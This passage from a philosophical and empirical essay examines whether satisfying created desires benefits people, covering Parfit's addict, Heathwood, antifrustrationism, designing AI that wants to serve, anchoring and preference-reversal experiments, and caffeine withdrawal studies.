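Parfit's defender could reply that the craving stops as soon as the needle goes in. But Heathwood requires desires to last, so the injection would then satisfy nothing and would no longer count as a benefit on the additive theory. The example therefore works only if people can keep wanting something that gives them no pleasure. The cocaine users kept pressing a button they had called worthless, which suggests that people can at least pursue something without enjoying it.

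### Being drawn to a thing and merely pursuing it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, which he calls genuine attraction, people want something when it appeals to them and they look forward to it with some enthusiasm. A man who visits a depressed friend out of duty on a beautiful afternoon wants to go in the behavioural sense, but he is genuinely attracted to a country walk instead. Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction matters for welfare.

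One of Heathwood's examples comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't enjoy the music or care about it. Turning on radios surely does him no good, and if Parfit's addict takes the drug in the same way, without being attracted to it, the injections do the addict no good either. But if the drug attracts the addict and has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that the addict is better off, even though the addict wishes not to be addicted.

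Fred Feldman gives a purer example of a desire that is created and then satisfied. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She now wants not to be eaten by one. In one sense this is among her strongest desires that day, since she would give up almost anything else to satisfy it, and she can be certain of satisfying it. On a theory that measures desires by what people would choose, the visitors have benefited her greatly. On Heathwood's theory, they did nothing for her, because the possibility is too remote to stir any feeling in her.

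This reply to Parfit seems the most useful, though it makes the evidence harder to get. Purchases and hours of use measure desire in the behavioural sense. Heathwood points out that economists like that sense partly because choices reveal it, and that genuine attraction is harder to measure because people may not choose what genuinely attracts them.

Heathwood acknowledges that, on his view, satisfying a desire can benefit someone even if a manipulator created it, as long as the attraction is genuine. In a case he calls the Brand-New Life, an eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with new friends and a career that don't interest you, and to give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would satisfy far more of your desires than you do now. Heathwood believes he would be better off accepting, but says that he wouldn't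 accept and that refusing doesn't seem irrational.

We might avoid his conclusion by judging the new life by the person's present desires. But then someone with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would be better off with their usual dull dinner, even if they would love the new food. The verdict would also depend on what the person chose, because the new life would be worse for those who decline it and better for those who accept. It is hard to find a rule that counts such discoveries as beneficial but not the pill, since both create desires and then satisfy them.

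### Desires not to have one's desires altered

Defenders of the additive theory can also look for desires missing from the sum. People may have desires they rarely think about, including a desire that nobody tamper with what they want. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* credits this idea of hidden desires to Yu (2022). If Parfit's addict has a hidden desire against tampering, the injection frustrates it. With the invented numbers above, that desire would need a strength of more than 6 a day to make the addict worse off.

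That isn't far-fetched, as many people would be horrified to learn that someone had drugged them into wanting something. But a manipulator could get around the reply by creating a stronger craving. With a craving of 20 instead of 8, the hidden desire would have to be stronger than 18. A more thorough manipulator could also erase the hidden desire. On Heathwood's version of the theory, a desire can be frustrated only while the person still has it, so nothing would then count against the craving. It is also hard to tell whether someone has a hidden desire, and a philosopher who assumes one whenever the theory gives an awkward answer hasn't really tested the theory.

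*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* presses this point with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happily married philosopher who loves his friends and mountain biking could take a pill that removes all these attachments. He would then want only to learn about the world, and would spend his days contentedly reading. By stipulation, his gains after the pill outweigh all his losses, including any from frustrating a hidden or global preference against taking it. The essay concludes that the pill would still be worse for him if he prefers not to take it, because satisfying new attitudes shouldn't make up for going against the ones he already has.

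Desires can also change to match whatever is already the case. *The Desire Machine* describes an operation that makes people want everything that actually happens. Afterwards they have no unmet desires and no reason to do anything, so they become lethargic. This is the most extreme case of adaptive preference, yet the additive theory implies that these people are as well off as possible.

One answer is that a change of desire should grow out of the desires a person already has, and the change made by the operation doesn't. *The Desire Machine* rejects this answer because ordinary growing up fails the same test. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. The coherence requirement might also give people a reason to stay out of the machine without implying that life is any worse for those who enter.

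The paper's own proposal is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how worthwhile the thing desired is for that person to want. If a craving for Parfit's drug had a weight of 0.1, each morning's injection would be worth 0.8 instead of 8, too little to outweigh the unmet wish to be free of the craving. This gives sensible answers, but somebody has to set the weights, and knowing what people want is no longer enough to tell whether they are better off. A study of users could estimate how strongly they want something, but not how much it is worth wanting.

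### Fehige and the satisfied extra preference

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had it. He calls this view antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, frustrated preferences still make a life worse, so the aim is to have as few of them as possible.

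On this view, Parfit's injections have no value, and the addict's regret still counts. The table applies the main theories to the same invented numbers over one year, on the assumption that the addict's wish to be free of the drug has full weight under every theory.

| Theory | Morning desires | Unmet wish to be free of the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +2,920 | −730 | +2,190 |
| Global preferences only | Not counted | −730 | −730 |
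| Genuine attraction, if the drug appeals to the addict | +2,920 | −730 | +2,190 |
| Genuine attraction, if it doesn't | 0 | −730 | −730 |
| Fitting desires, with a weight of 0.1 for the craving | +292 | −730 | −438 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | −730 | −730 |

Antifrustrationism suits cases of created desire very well. On this view, a firm that creates a want and then satisfies it at best leaves its customers no better off than before, and it exposes them to a loss if the supply fails or the price goes up. Galbraith's man with the demons should clearly try to get rid of them, and we can see why without tracing the origin of his desire for silk shirts.

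The drawback is that a very happy new life adds no value either. Suppose a child will grow up to satisfy every desire she ever has. If only preferences matter, her life has zero value, the same as if she had never existed. A single unmet wish would make its value negative, and few people can believe that it would then have been better, as far as preferences go, if this extremely fortunate person had never been born.

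Within a single life, the view also implies that the man whose friend dragged him to concerts gained nothing by coming to love them. A defender could say that he always wanted to enjoy himself and that concerts satisfy this older desire. That's reasonable, but a company selling him an addictive game could say the same. The view deals well with suppliers who create desires but badly with those who extinguish them, since it seems to give no reason to object to the desire machine, which removes all frustration.

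Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, defends a weaker claim about our reasons for acquiring desires, which leaves open whether satisfying them is good. In his version of Parfit's case, Mary is deciding whether to try a drug that will give her an intense desire for it every morning. If her dealer has no steady supply that she can afford, she has a reason not to start. If the dealer can supply her for free indefinitely, that alone gives her no reason to start. Li thinks this would hold even if the unmet desire caused her no displeasure, though he grants that some people will disagree.

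Li sees the same pattern elsewhere. Many people think we have a reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. Someone who doesn't care how much a cloud weighs has a reason to avoid a book that would leave her with a false belief about it, but no reason to read one just because it would leave her with a true belief. Li proposes that in all these cases we have reason to improve what exists and to avoid adding anything bad, but no reason to add new things merely because they would be good.

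Li's version accounts better for literature and music. He allows that there may be reasons to acquire a desire for knowledge or beauty, but they come from the worth of the knowledge or beauty, not from the prospect of satisfying the desire. A teacher could then defend giving her pupils a taste for novels by arguing that the novels are worth reading, but a supplier's promise to keep his customers stocked would not by itself give them a reason to acquire a desire for his product.

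### Designing minds that want to serve

In the cases so far, the person existed before the desire and could have gone without it. But a designer who builds a mind can install its desires from the start. In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen (2012) argues that it would be possible and permissible to design people, artificial or organic, who by nature want to do tasks we find unpleasant. Laundry is his usual example. Human beings didn't choose their basic desires either, and we don't think a fondness for sugar or for our children is worthless because evolution produced it. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants, unlike a slave, whose master forces him to work against his will.

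The never-exposed comparison can't be made here because the robot has no alternative life without its love of laundry. If the designers hadn't installed that desire, they would have built a different mind or none at all. Hidden desires don't help either, since the designers can leave them out. On the additive theory, the designers do the robot more good the more intensely they make it want to wash clothes. On antifrustrationism, they earn no credit for creating the robot, and doing so is objectionable only if some of its desires go unmet, perhaps on days when there is no laundry.

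Heathwood would first ask whether laundry appeals to the robot at all. He imagines a chess player that has goals and pursues them skilfully but is attracted to nothing, so it neither enjoys winning nor minds losing. He thinks that nothing, including winning, is good for it. If he is right, a machine that washes clothes tirelessly may not benefit from doing so. Neither reliable work nor reports of enthusiasm that its designers had trained it to produce would settle whether laundry appeals to it.

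In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe with the moral status of a human being, built to want nothing more than to dive into the sun on a short scientific mission. They suppose that its enthusiasm is real and that it dies delighted, but they think its designers have still done wrong. They propose that any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as we do should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it.

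Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection doesn't depend on any unmet desire. If the probe's life matters as much as a human life, a probe that sacrifices it for some measurements has badly misjudged its own worth, and its designers made sure that it would. Petersen can fairly reply that the objection applies much more to suicidal missions than to laundry. A robot seems to meet both of Schwitzgebel and Garza's conditions if it likes washing clothes, would object to dying for clean shirts and is free to take up something else. Adam Bales (2025) goes further in *Against Willing Servitude*, arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

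The freedom condition is hard to check, because a designer could build a mind that explores other values and always comes back to laundry. One sign of real freedom would be if some of the robots gave up laundry. If thousands of them explored other ways of life and every one returned to it, we could reasonably suspect that the designers had fixed the result.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* mentions artificial minds as the most likely future case of Arneson's pill, since their owners may be able to reprogram what they care about. The essay favours "preference-affecting views", on which satisfying preferences is good but creating new satisfied preferences is not good in itself. If an existing robot loves gardening and would hate to lose that love, reprogramming it to love laundry is bad for it, even if it is happy doing laundry afterwards. On the same view,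 building a robot that loves laundry from the beginning is not bad in this way, because the robot had no earlier preferences to override.

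## Laboratory experiments on preferences formed by asking and choosing

We need to know what people preferred beforehand to tell whether a supplier satisfied an existing preference or replaced it with a new one. This can be hard to establish. In psychologists' experiments, the same people rank the same options differently depending on how the experimenter asks, and they sometimes like an option better simply because they chose it.

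### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone offers you either of these bets:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average they pay almost exactly the same:

safe bet: (0.99 × $4) − (0.01 × $1) = $3.95

long shot: (0.33 × $16) − (0.67 × $2) = $3.94

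Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students this pair and others like it, and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot in 88 per cent of pairs. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

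Carelessness doesn't explain these contradictions well, because careless people should contradict themselves in both directions. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1 per cent. They weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong in the pairs where they later contradicted themselves as in the pairs where they didn't.

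Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, then adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less. The students' selling prices fit this account, since they averaged $3.56 above the expected value for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safe bets. Reversals were less common when other students named the most they would pay to play, instead of the least they would accept to sell.

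The pattern also held when people played for real money. Fourteen students went through each pair of bets three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played their bets on a roulette wheel. They still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in 5 per cent.

People with such preferences can lose money without placing a bet. Suppose a woman values the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather have the safe bet. A dealer can sell her the long shot for $8, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that from her for $4. She is now $4 poorer and has neither bet, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Slovic reports that some participants stuck to their answers even though this made them exploitable in this way.

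The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments that they said were designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott paid people to take the task seriously, allowed them to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly.

Economists had usually assumed that each person already has a ranking of the options, and that choosing and pricing both reveal it. Similarly, we expect the same stone to come out heavier whether we compare two stones on a pan balance or weigh each one separately. Slovic concludes that, for complex or unfamiliar things, people often have no such "master list".

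Preference reversals don't strictly show that people have no underlying ranking, because one way of measuring it may be less accurate than another. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of the long shot. People put a price on the bet but would have taken that amount in cash if offered a choice between the two. Perhaps people do have a ranking that shows in their choices, and naming a price distorts it.

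But choices can be distorted too. In another experiment, 67 per cent of people preferred a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life to a more economical one. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing, such as the cost of one programme, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people give the most important consideration extra weight when they choose, partly because this makes the choice easier to justify. Similarly, 41 per cent of participants in a study of environmental values chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and it's hard to say which answer shows what they really preferred.

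If two reasonable ways of asking give opposite rankings, there may be no single earlier preference to compare with, which makes it hard to apply the counterfactual definition of a created desire. Researchers can at least ask in the same way before and after exposure to the system, so that they don't mistake a change in method for a change in what people want.

### Prices that depend on an irrelevant number

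An experimenter can also change people's valuations without changing the method. In the best-known demonstration, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, a US identification number. They then stated the most they would pay. Some of them would actually have to buy, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate their maximum.

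Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the better wine, the averages were $38 and $12. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which of two similar things they preferred but to have little idea what either was worth to them.

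To test whether this was just ignorance about the products, Ariely and colleagues used an experience that people could sample first. They played an unpleasant high-pitched sound over headphones to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and didn't ask the rest. Everyone then named the least they would accept for hearing the sound again. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and 44 cents in the group that wasn't asked. People wanted more money for longer sounds, but the gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

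Another experiment suggests that the anchor changed the price people demanded but not how much they disliked the sound. It used longer sounds, with each person's social security number as the anchor. People with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average, against $3.55 for people with low numbers. Everyone then ranked the sound among ten other nuisances. On average it came just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of discovering they had bought spoiled milk. The anchor had no significant effect on this ranking.

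A researcher who looked only at prices would have concluded that one group minded the sound 62 per cent more than the other, although by their own ranking the two groups minded it about equally. Anyone who uses willingness to pay to detect a created desire risks the same mistake.

Later experiments with consumer goods have mostly found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran new experiments to work out why the results disagreed. The table shows, for similar products, the ratio of what the fifth of participants with the highest anchors offered to what the fifth with the lowest anchors offered. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

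| Product | Ariely and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or art book | 2.34 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Keyboard | 3.46 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Chocolates | 2.16 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Trackball or mouse | 3.03 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

Yoon and colleagues found an intermediate effect. Across all the products in that experiment, each extra dollar on the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents. Yoon and colleagues also compared social security numbers with numbers drawn from a deck of cards, and students in a marketing class with students who signed up for a laboratory study. In a second experiment, they described the task either as a lesson or as research. None of these differences explained the disagreement, but the anchors had more effect when they covered more of the range of prices that people might plausibly pay.

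People may also take the anchor as a hint about what the product is worth. In two earlier experiments by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, 34 and 15 per cent of participants said they considered their social security number informative. If people do treat the anchor as a hint, part of the effect comes from a mistaken belief and may disappear when they find out that the number means nothing. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on all kinds of numerical judgement, found a large effect overall but reduced or null effects when the anchors were random numbers or when people had an incentive to answer well. People have some reason to trust a price tag or a recommender system's predicted rating, so these may influence them more than a random number does.

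The economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List said they had failed to replicate one of the Ariely experiments. But Uri, Joe and Leif argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that irrelevant numbers can affect what people offer for ordinary goods, but usually by much less than the $56 keyboard example implies.

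### Liking what one has chosen

A supplier rarely controls how much customers think a product is worth, but it does get them to choose. If choosing a product makes people like it more, then each sale creates some of the preference that seems to justify it.

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing an item changes how much people like it. In his method, as Sharot (2010) describes it, people rate a number of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. They now rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have commonly attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). Someone who chooses a red bicycle over a blue one must accept the red one's faults and give up the blue one's good points, and can feel better by deciding that the red one was much nicer.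 But the change may begin before the choice, since people also revise their preferences while they are still deciding (Simon, 2007).

For about fifty years most psychologists accepted Brehm's result. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change.

An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster and a lamp at 5 out of 10. These ratings are rough. In fact half of them value the toaster at 5.5 and the lamp at 4.5, and the other half value them the opposite way round. They all choose one of the two, and 80 per cent in each half pick the one they value more. They then rate both items again, and this time their ratings are accurate on average:

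chosen item: (0.8 × 5.5) + (0.2 × 4.5) = 5.3

rejected item: (0.8 × 4.5) + (0.2 × 5.5) = 4.7

The gap has grown from 0 to 0.6, as Brehm would have predicted, but all 100 people still value the toaster and the lamp exactly as they did at the start. The experimenter has only learned from their choices which item most of them already liked better.

Chen and Risen supported their argument with a mathematical proof, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though a more limited version holds. Brehm's design is still flawed after this correction. Fixed preferences don't always produce the gap, but the example shows that they can, and an experimenter who sees only the ratings can't tell whether they did.

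One remedy is to have a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice can't have caused any gap in the second ratings between the items they later choose and those they reject. If, for example, that gap is 0.6 in this group and 0.9 among people who chose after the first rating but before the second, choosing accounts for only the remaining 0.3.

Another remedy is to make people believe they have chosen when they haven't. Sharot's participants thought they were choosing subliminally between holiday destinations, but a computer had picked for them at random. A random pick can't reveal existing preferences, yet people in experiments of this kind typically later rate the "chosen" option higher.

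Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with designs that avoid the artefact, covering 2,191 people. On average, choosing moved people's evaluations by 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that journals' preference for positive results explained the effect. This is good evidence for Brehm's claim that choosing changes preferences, though the change is fairly modest.

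Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, doubt that the effect matters much for economics. They point out that most of the studies ask for ratings rather than real choices, often of vague options such as a holiday described only by its destination. They also object to deceiving participants. In their own large online experiment with a British sample, people chose between lotteries for real money. Each participant first compared a target lottery with another. The experimenters decided at random whether the other lottery was plainly better or plainly worse, so almost anyone who likes money would choose or reject the target as intended. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, where neither was plainly better.

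If choosing something creates a preference for it, people who had just chosen the target should have picked it more often in the second choice than people who had just rejected it. The two groups picked it almost equally often, which is evidence against the idea that any choice makes people fonder of what they picked. But someone who takes the obviously better of two lotteries gives up nothing and has no discomfort to relieve, so the result is compatible with Enisman and colleagues' finding about harder choices. Most real purchases are more like the harder choices, because the buyer gives up money or a rival product.

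### Defending a choice one never made

Johansson (2013) studied how choice blindness can change what people prefer. In the standard experiment, a participant looks at two photographs of faces and says which is more attractive. The experimenter then uses a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asks why the participant chose it. People often fail to notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made. When they later see the same two faces, they become more likely to choose the one they originally rejected.

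Chen and Risen's artefact can't easily explain this, because the participant's original choice had revealed a preference for the other face. Apparently people come to prefer something partly because they believe they chose it.

This is manufactured endorsement on a small scale. A participant who has just sincerely explained why the face in the photograph is attractive would presumably approve of liking it, even though the experimenter created that liking by sleight of hand. People might be harder to fool about a desire they had lived with for years, but they would also have had years to think of reasons for it.

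### Discovered tastes and inherent tastes

Not everyone thinks such experiments reveal much about ordinary preferences. In 1996 Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed what economists call the discovered preference hypothesis. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's summary, people don't know their true tastes at first but discover them, at least partly, through experience. If so, inconsistent answers about unfamiliar bets are beginners' mistakes and should become rarer with practice.

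Some evidence supports this. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. But a person who loses money every time she contradicts herself has good reason to become consistent, whether or not she has a true preference to discover. She could stop the losses either by lowering her price for the long shot or by starting to choose it.

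A better test is whether the valuations of people who start from different anchors move closer together, as they should if experience reveals a taste. Ariely and colleagues checked this by auctioning the chance to earn money by listening to the unpleasant sound. People in groups of six to eight wrote down their bids, and the experimenter posted all the bids on a board. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups came no closer to each other. Groups that had started with an anchor of $1 kept asking for much more than groups that had started with 10 cents, and their members earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

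The same researchers also gave students several anchors in a row, each with a different but similarly unpleasant noise. Some students saw anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others saw them in reverse. For the last noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though the first group's last anchor was the lower one. Ariely and colleagues infer that a first valuation is easy to influence but then sets a precedent for later ones. For example, a woman who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine would be willing to pay at least that much for a better one. If they're right, a preference can become stable very quickly, and its stability is not evidence that she discovered it.

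Plott could reply that nine rounds of an unpleasant noise are a poor substitute for years of shopping. The bidders saw only the bids of people who had started from the same anchor, whereas real shoppers encounter many prices and opinions. That seems a fair objection. The experiments show that preferences can become stable without discovery, but not that most stable preferences form this way.

Simonson objects that laboratories exaggerate how much people construct their preferences, because people also have inherent tastes that emerge when they use a product. Experimenters do tend to study choices between options of similar value. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets so that each pair paid about the same on average, and Brehm's method pairs items that people rated about equally. In such cases a small influence is enough to reverse a ranking. Nobody would expect an anchor such as a social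 security number to reverse a strong preference, and even in the most famous anchoring experiment nearly everyone preferred the better wine.

The ranking of nuisances also supports Simonson. The participants had heard the sound, and the anchor didn't change how annoying they found it compared with a missed bus or a blood test. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample. People may have strong inherent tastes about sweetness or loud noise but weak ones about many of the things firms sell.

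Slovic and Simonson disagree less than they appear to. Slovic applies the constructive view mainly to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments, while Simonson's case is strongest for things that people can taste, hear or sleep on. A firm that launches a new kind of product therefore has the best chance of shaping what people prefer, and customers may judge later prices against its launch price. It probably has much less influence over how they rank familiar products, such as breakfasts they have eaten hundreds of times.

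These experiments are useful for studying created desires because the experimenters decided at random who would see an anchor. The people who saw none show roughly how the others would have answered without one. A comparison with people who were never exposed is much harder to make for coffee drinkers. Compared with seeing no anchor, seeing the 50-cent anchor raised the price people put on the sound by about 16 cents, and seeing the 10-cent anchor made no significant difference.

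But that session lasted 25 minutes, and nobody left it with a new craving. Experiments on whether people come to like what they have chosen also usually measure the change within minutes. To show that a supplier had created a lasting want, researchers would have to randomly give a product to some people and not others, wait for the novelty to wear off, and then see which group made more effort to get it. A few economists have come close by giving people free supplies and tracking what they buy once the supplies stop. For a physical want like the coffee drinker's, researchers can also take the substance away and measure the effect on her.

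## Trials of bodily wants: caffeine, nicotine, salt and sugar

The psychologist Harry Hollingworth published the first rigorous human study of caffeine in 1912. The Coca-Cola Company paid for it because it was fighting a lawsuit over the allegedly harmful caffeine in its drink. According to Rogers and colleagues, Hollingworth gave 15 people caffeine and placebo on alternate days. Caffeine made them tap a metal rod faster, though it also made their hands shake, and he thought his results seemed to justify the world's consumption of caffeinated drinks. But over 27 days he raised the dose from 65 to 390 mg, the amount in nearly four cups of ground coffee. By the end his participants may have become dependent, in which case they were in withdrawal on the placebo days.

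Many later studies have a similar weakness. The experimenter asks coffee drinkers to go without caffeine overnight, gives some caffeine and others a placebo, and finds that the caffeine group is more alert. Random assignment supports the conclusion that caffeine caused the difference. But coffee drinkers on placebo aren't in their normal state, so the experiment measures relief from withdrawal and can't show whether caffeine also has a net benefit. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* (Chmiel, Malinowska and Kurpas, 2026) reviewed 63 controlled studies of caffeine and the brain's electrical responses, and found that researchers still control inconsistently for habitual use and withdrawal.

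Other comparison groups can help:

- People who consume little or no caffeine, given a placebo, stand in for the coffee drinker as she would be if she had never started.
- Coffee drinkers who have given up for weeks show how she would feel once withdrawal had passed. Researchers can decide at random who gives up for weeks and who for one night, so the groups should be alike, but everyone in them has a history of drinking coffee.
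- Coffee drinkers who take extra caffeine on top of their usual amount show whether it does anything when there is little or no withdrawal to relieve. This tells us about another cup, not about the habit as a whole.

### Alertness, jitters and speed

In 1969 Avram Goldstein and colleagues compared 38 housewives who drank at least five cups of coffee a day with 18 who drank none. By Rogers and colleagues' account, the women went without caffeine overnight and then drank decaffeinated coffee after breakfast. On some days, without the women knowing which, it contained 150 or 300 mg of added caffeine. The coffee drinkers began the morning less alert than the non-drinkers. Caffeine made the coffee drinkers more alert over the next two hours, but even 300 mg only brought them up to the level of the non-drinkers on placebo. It made the non-drinkers jittery but hardly more alert, even though they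 had room to improve. On placebo they rated their alertness at only 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The coffee drinkers seemed to be getting from five cups a day what the other women had without coffee. But if regular use makes people tolerant to caffeine's alerting effect, caffeine must have that effect to begin with, and the non-drinkers should have felt it.

Rogers and colleagues suspected that "alertness" conflates being awake with being able to concentrate, so they measured the two separately. They tested 369 people. The 157 light users took less than 40 mg of caffeine a day, about the amount in a British cup of tea, and averaged 10 mg. The 212 regular users took more and averaged 235 mg. Everyone had to avoid caffeine from seven the evening before the test, and saliva samples confirmed that they had. The table gives the average scores at 10.30 the next morning, with ratings on a scale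 from 0 to 8.

| Measure | Light users | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Mental alertness | 5.33 | 5.02 |
| Sleepiness | 2.01 | 2.35 |
| Anxiety and jitteriness | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Simple reaction time | 391 ms | 402 ms |
| Errors in a choice task | 8.18 | 9.92 |

These differences were all small, and only those in reaction time and errors were statistically significant. The researchers then randomly assigned people to take either placebo capsules or caffeine (100 mg at 11.15 and 150 mg at 12.45), and tested them again in the afternoon.

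By then the regular users on placebo were sleepier and less mentally alert than everyone else, and they did worse on every task except tapping. Regular users on caffeine were almost exactly as alert and as sleepy as light users on placebo. This is what we would expect if caffeine only relieves withdrawal. If it also raised regular users' alertness above normal, they should have been more alert than the light users on placebo.

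Caffeine did make the light users less sleepy. It also made them more anxious and jittery, and those whose anxiety rose most tended to gain least in mental alertness. On average the two effects cancelled out, which may be why Goldstein's non-drinkers noticed so little. The regular users didn't become jittery, presumably because they had developed a tolerance to that effect.

Speed was different. In the afternoon, people pressed a key as soon as a star appeared on the screen, with these average times:

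regular users: 485 ms on placebo, 417 ms on caffeine

light users: 437 ms on placebo, 420 ms on caffeine

If light users on placebo show how regular users would have done had they never taken up caffeine, then 20 ms of the regular users' 68 ms of relief is net benefit, and the other 48 ms makes up for a deficit that regular use created. Rogers and colleagues divide it slightly differently, treating the light users' gain of 17 ms as caffeine's pure effect on movement and attributing the rest, about 52 ms, to withdrawal. Only the regular users on placebo got markedly slower as the task went on, which suggests that withdrawal made it hard for them to keep paying attention.

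Tapping a key as fast as possible needs very little thought. Caffeine added 6.1 taps in 30 seconds for light users and 6.7 for regular users, from a morning average of about 184. Going without caffeine slowed neither group. This looks like a real benefit that doesn't wear off with regular use, though few people drink coffee for it.

The habit may not do the coffee drinker much harm either. Someone who has a cup soon after waking and a few more during the day may largely avoid withdrawal. But Rogers and colleagues think the relief from the first cup is enough to keep the habit going. They also suggest that the habit may begin with a benefit, because people usually first consume caffeine in small doses, such as in tea or cola. In another study, 75 mg reduced mental fatigue in people who rarely consumed caffeine, but 150 mg didn't. So the woman may have started drinking coffee because it woke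 her up, and continued because she got sleepy without it.

### The case against withdrawal relief

Andrew Smith, a psychologist at Cardiff University, has long disputed this account. In *Effects of repeated doses of caffeine on performance and alertness*, Hewlett and Smith tested 120 students at eight in the morning after a night without caffeine. Heavier users, lighter users and non-users scored about the same on mood, memory, reasoning and attention. The only significant difference was that lighter users had faster simple reactions than both other groups, which withdrawal can't explain.

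The students then had two drinks, each of which might contain 1 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight. After another round of tests, those who had taken one dose were about 14 per cent more alert than those who had taken none, and those who had taken two doses were 26 per cent more alert. Their scores on a task that required them to spot repeated numbers rose by 12 and 19 per cent. Hewlett and Smith argue that caffeine can't have been reversing withdrawal if there was no sign of withdrawal beforehand, and that a second dose shouldn't help if the first had already cured it. (A coffee-research institute has supported some of Smith's work on caffeine, which is worth knowing but doesn't refute him.)

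In *Caffeine and alertness* (2014), Rogers answered arguments of this kind by saying that a second dose may help because the first didn't fully reverse withdrawal. That is plausible in the Cardiff study, where the first dose for someone weighing 70 kg was about 70 mg, less than a cup of ground coffee contains. He also replied that failing to find a difference between users and non-users is weak evidence that there isn't one. Before the Cardiff tests, the heavier users rated themselves less alert than the non-users, at 203 against 221, but the ratings varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. After the tests, the heavier users rated themselves slightly more alert than the non-users.

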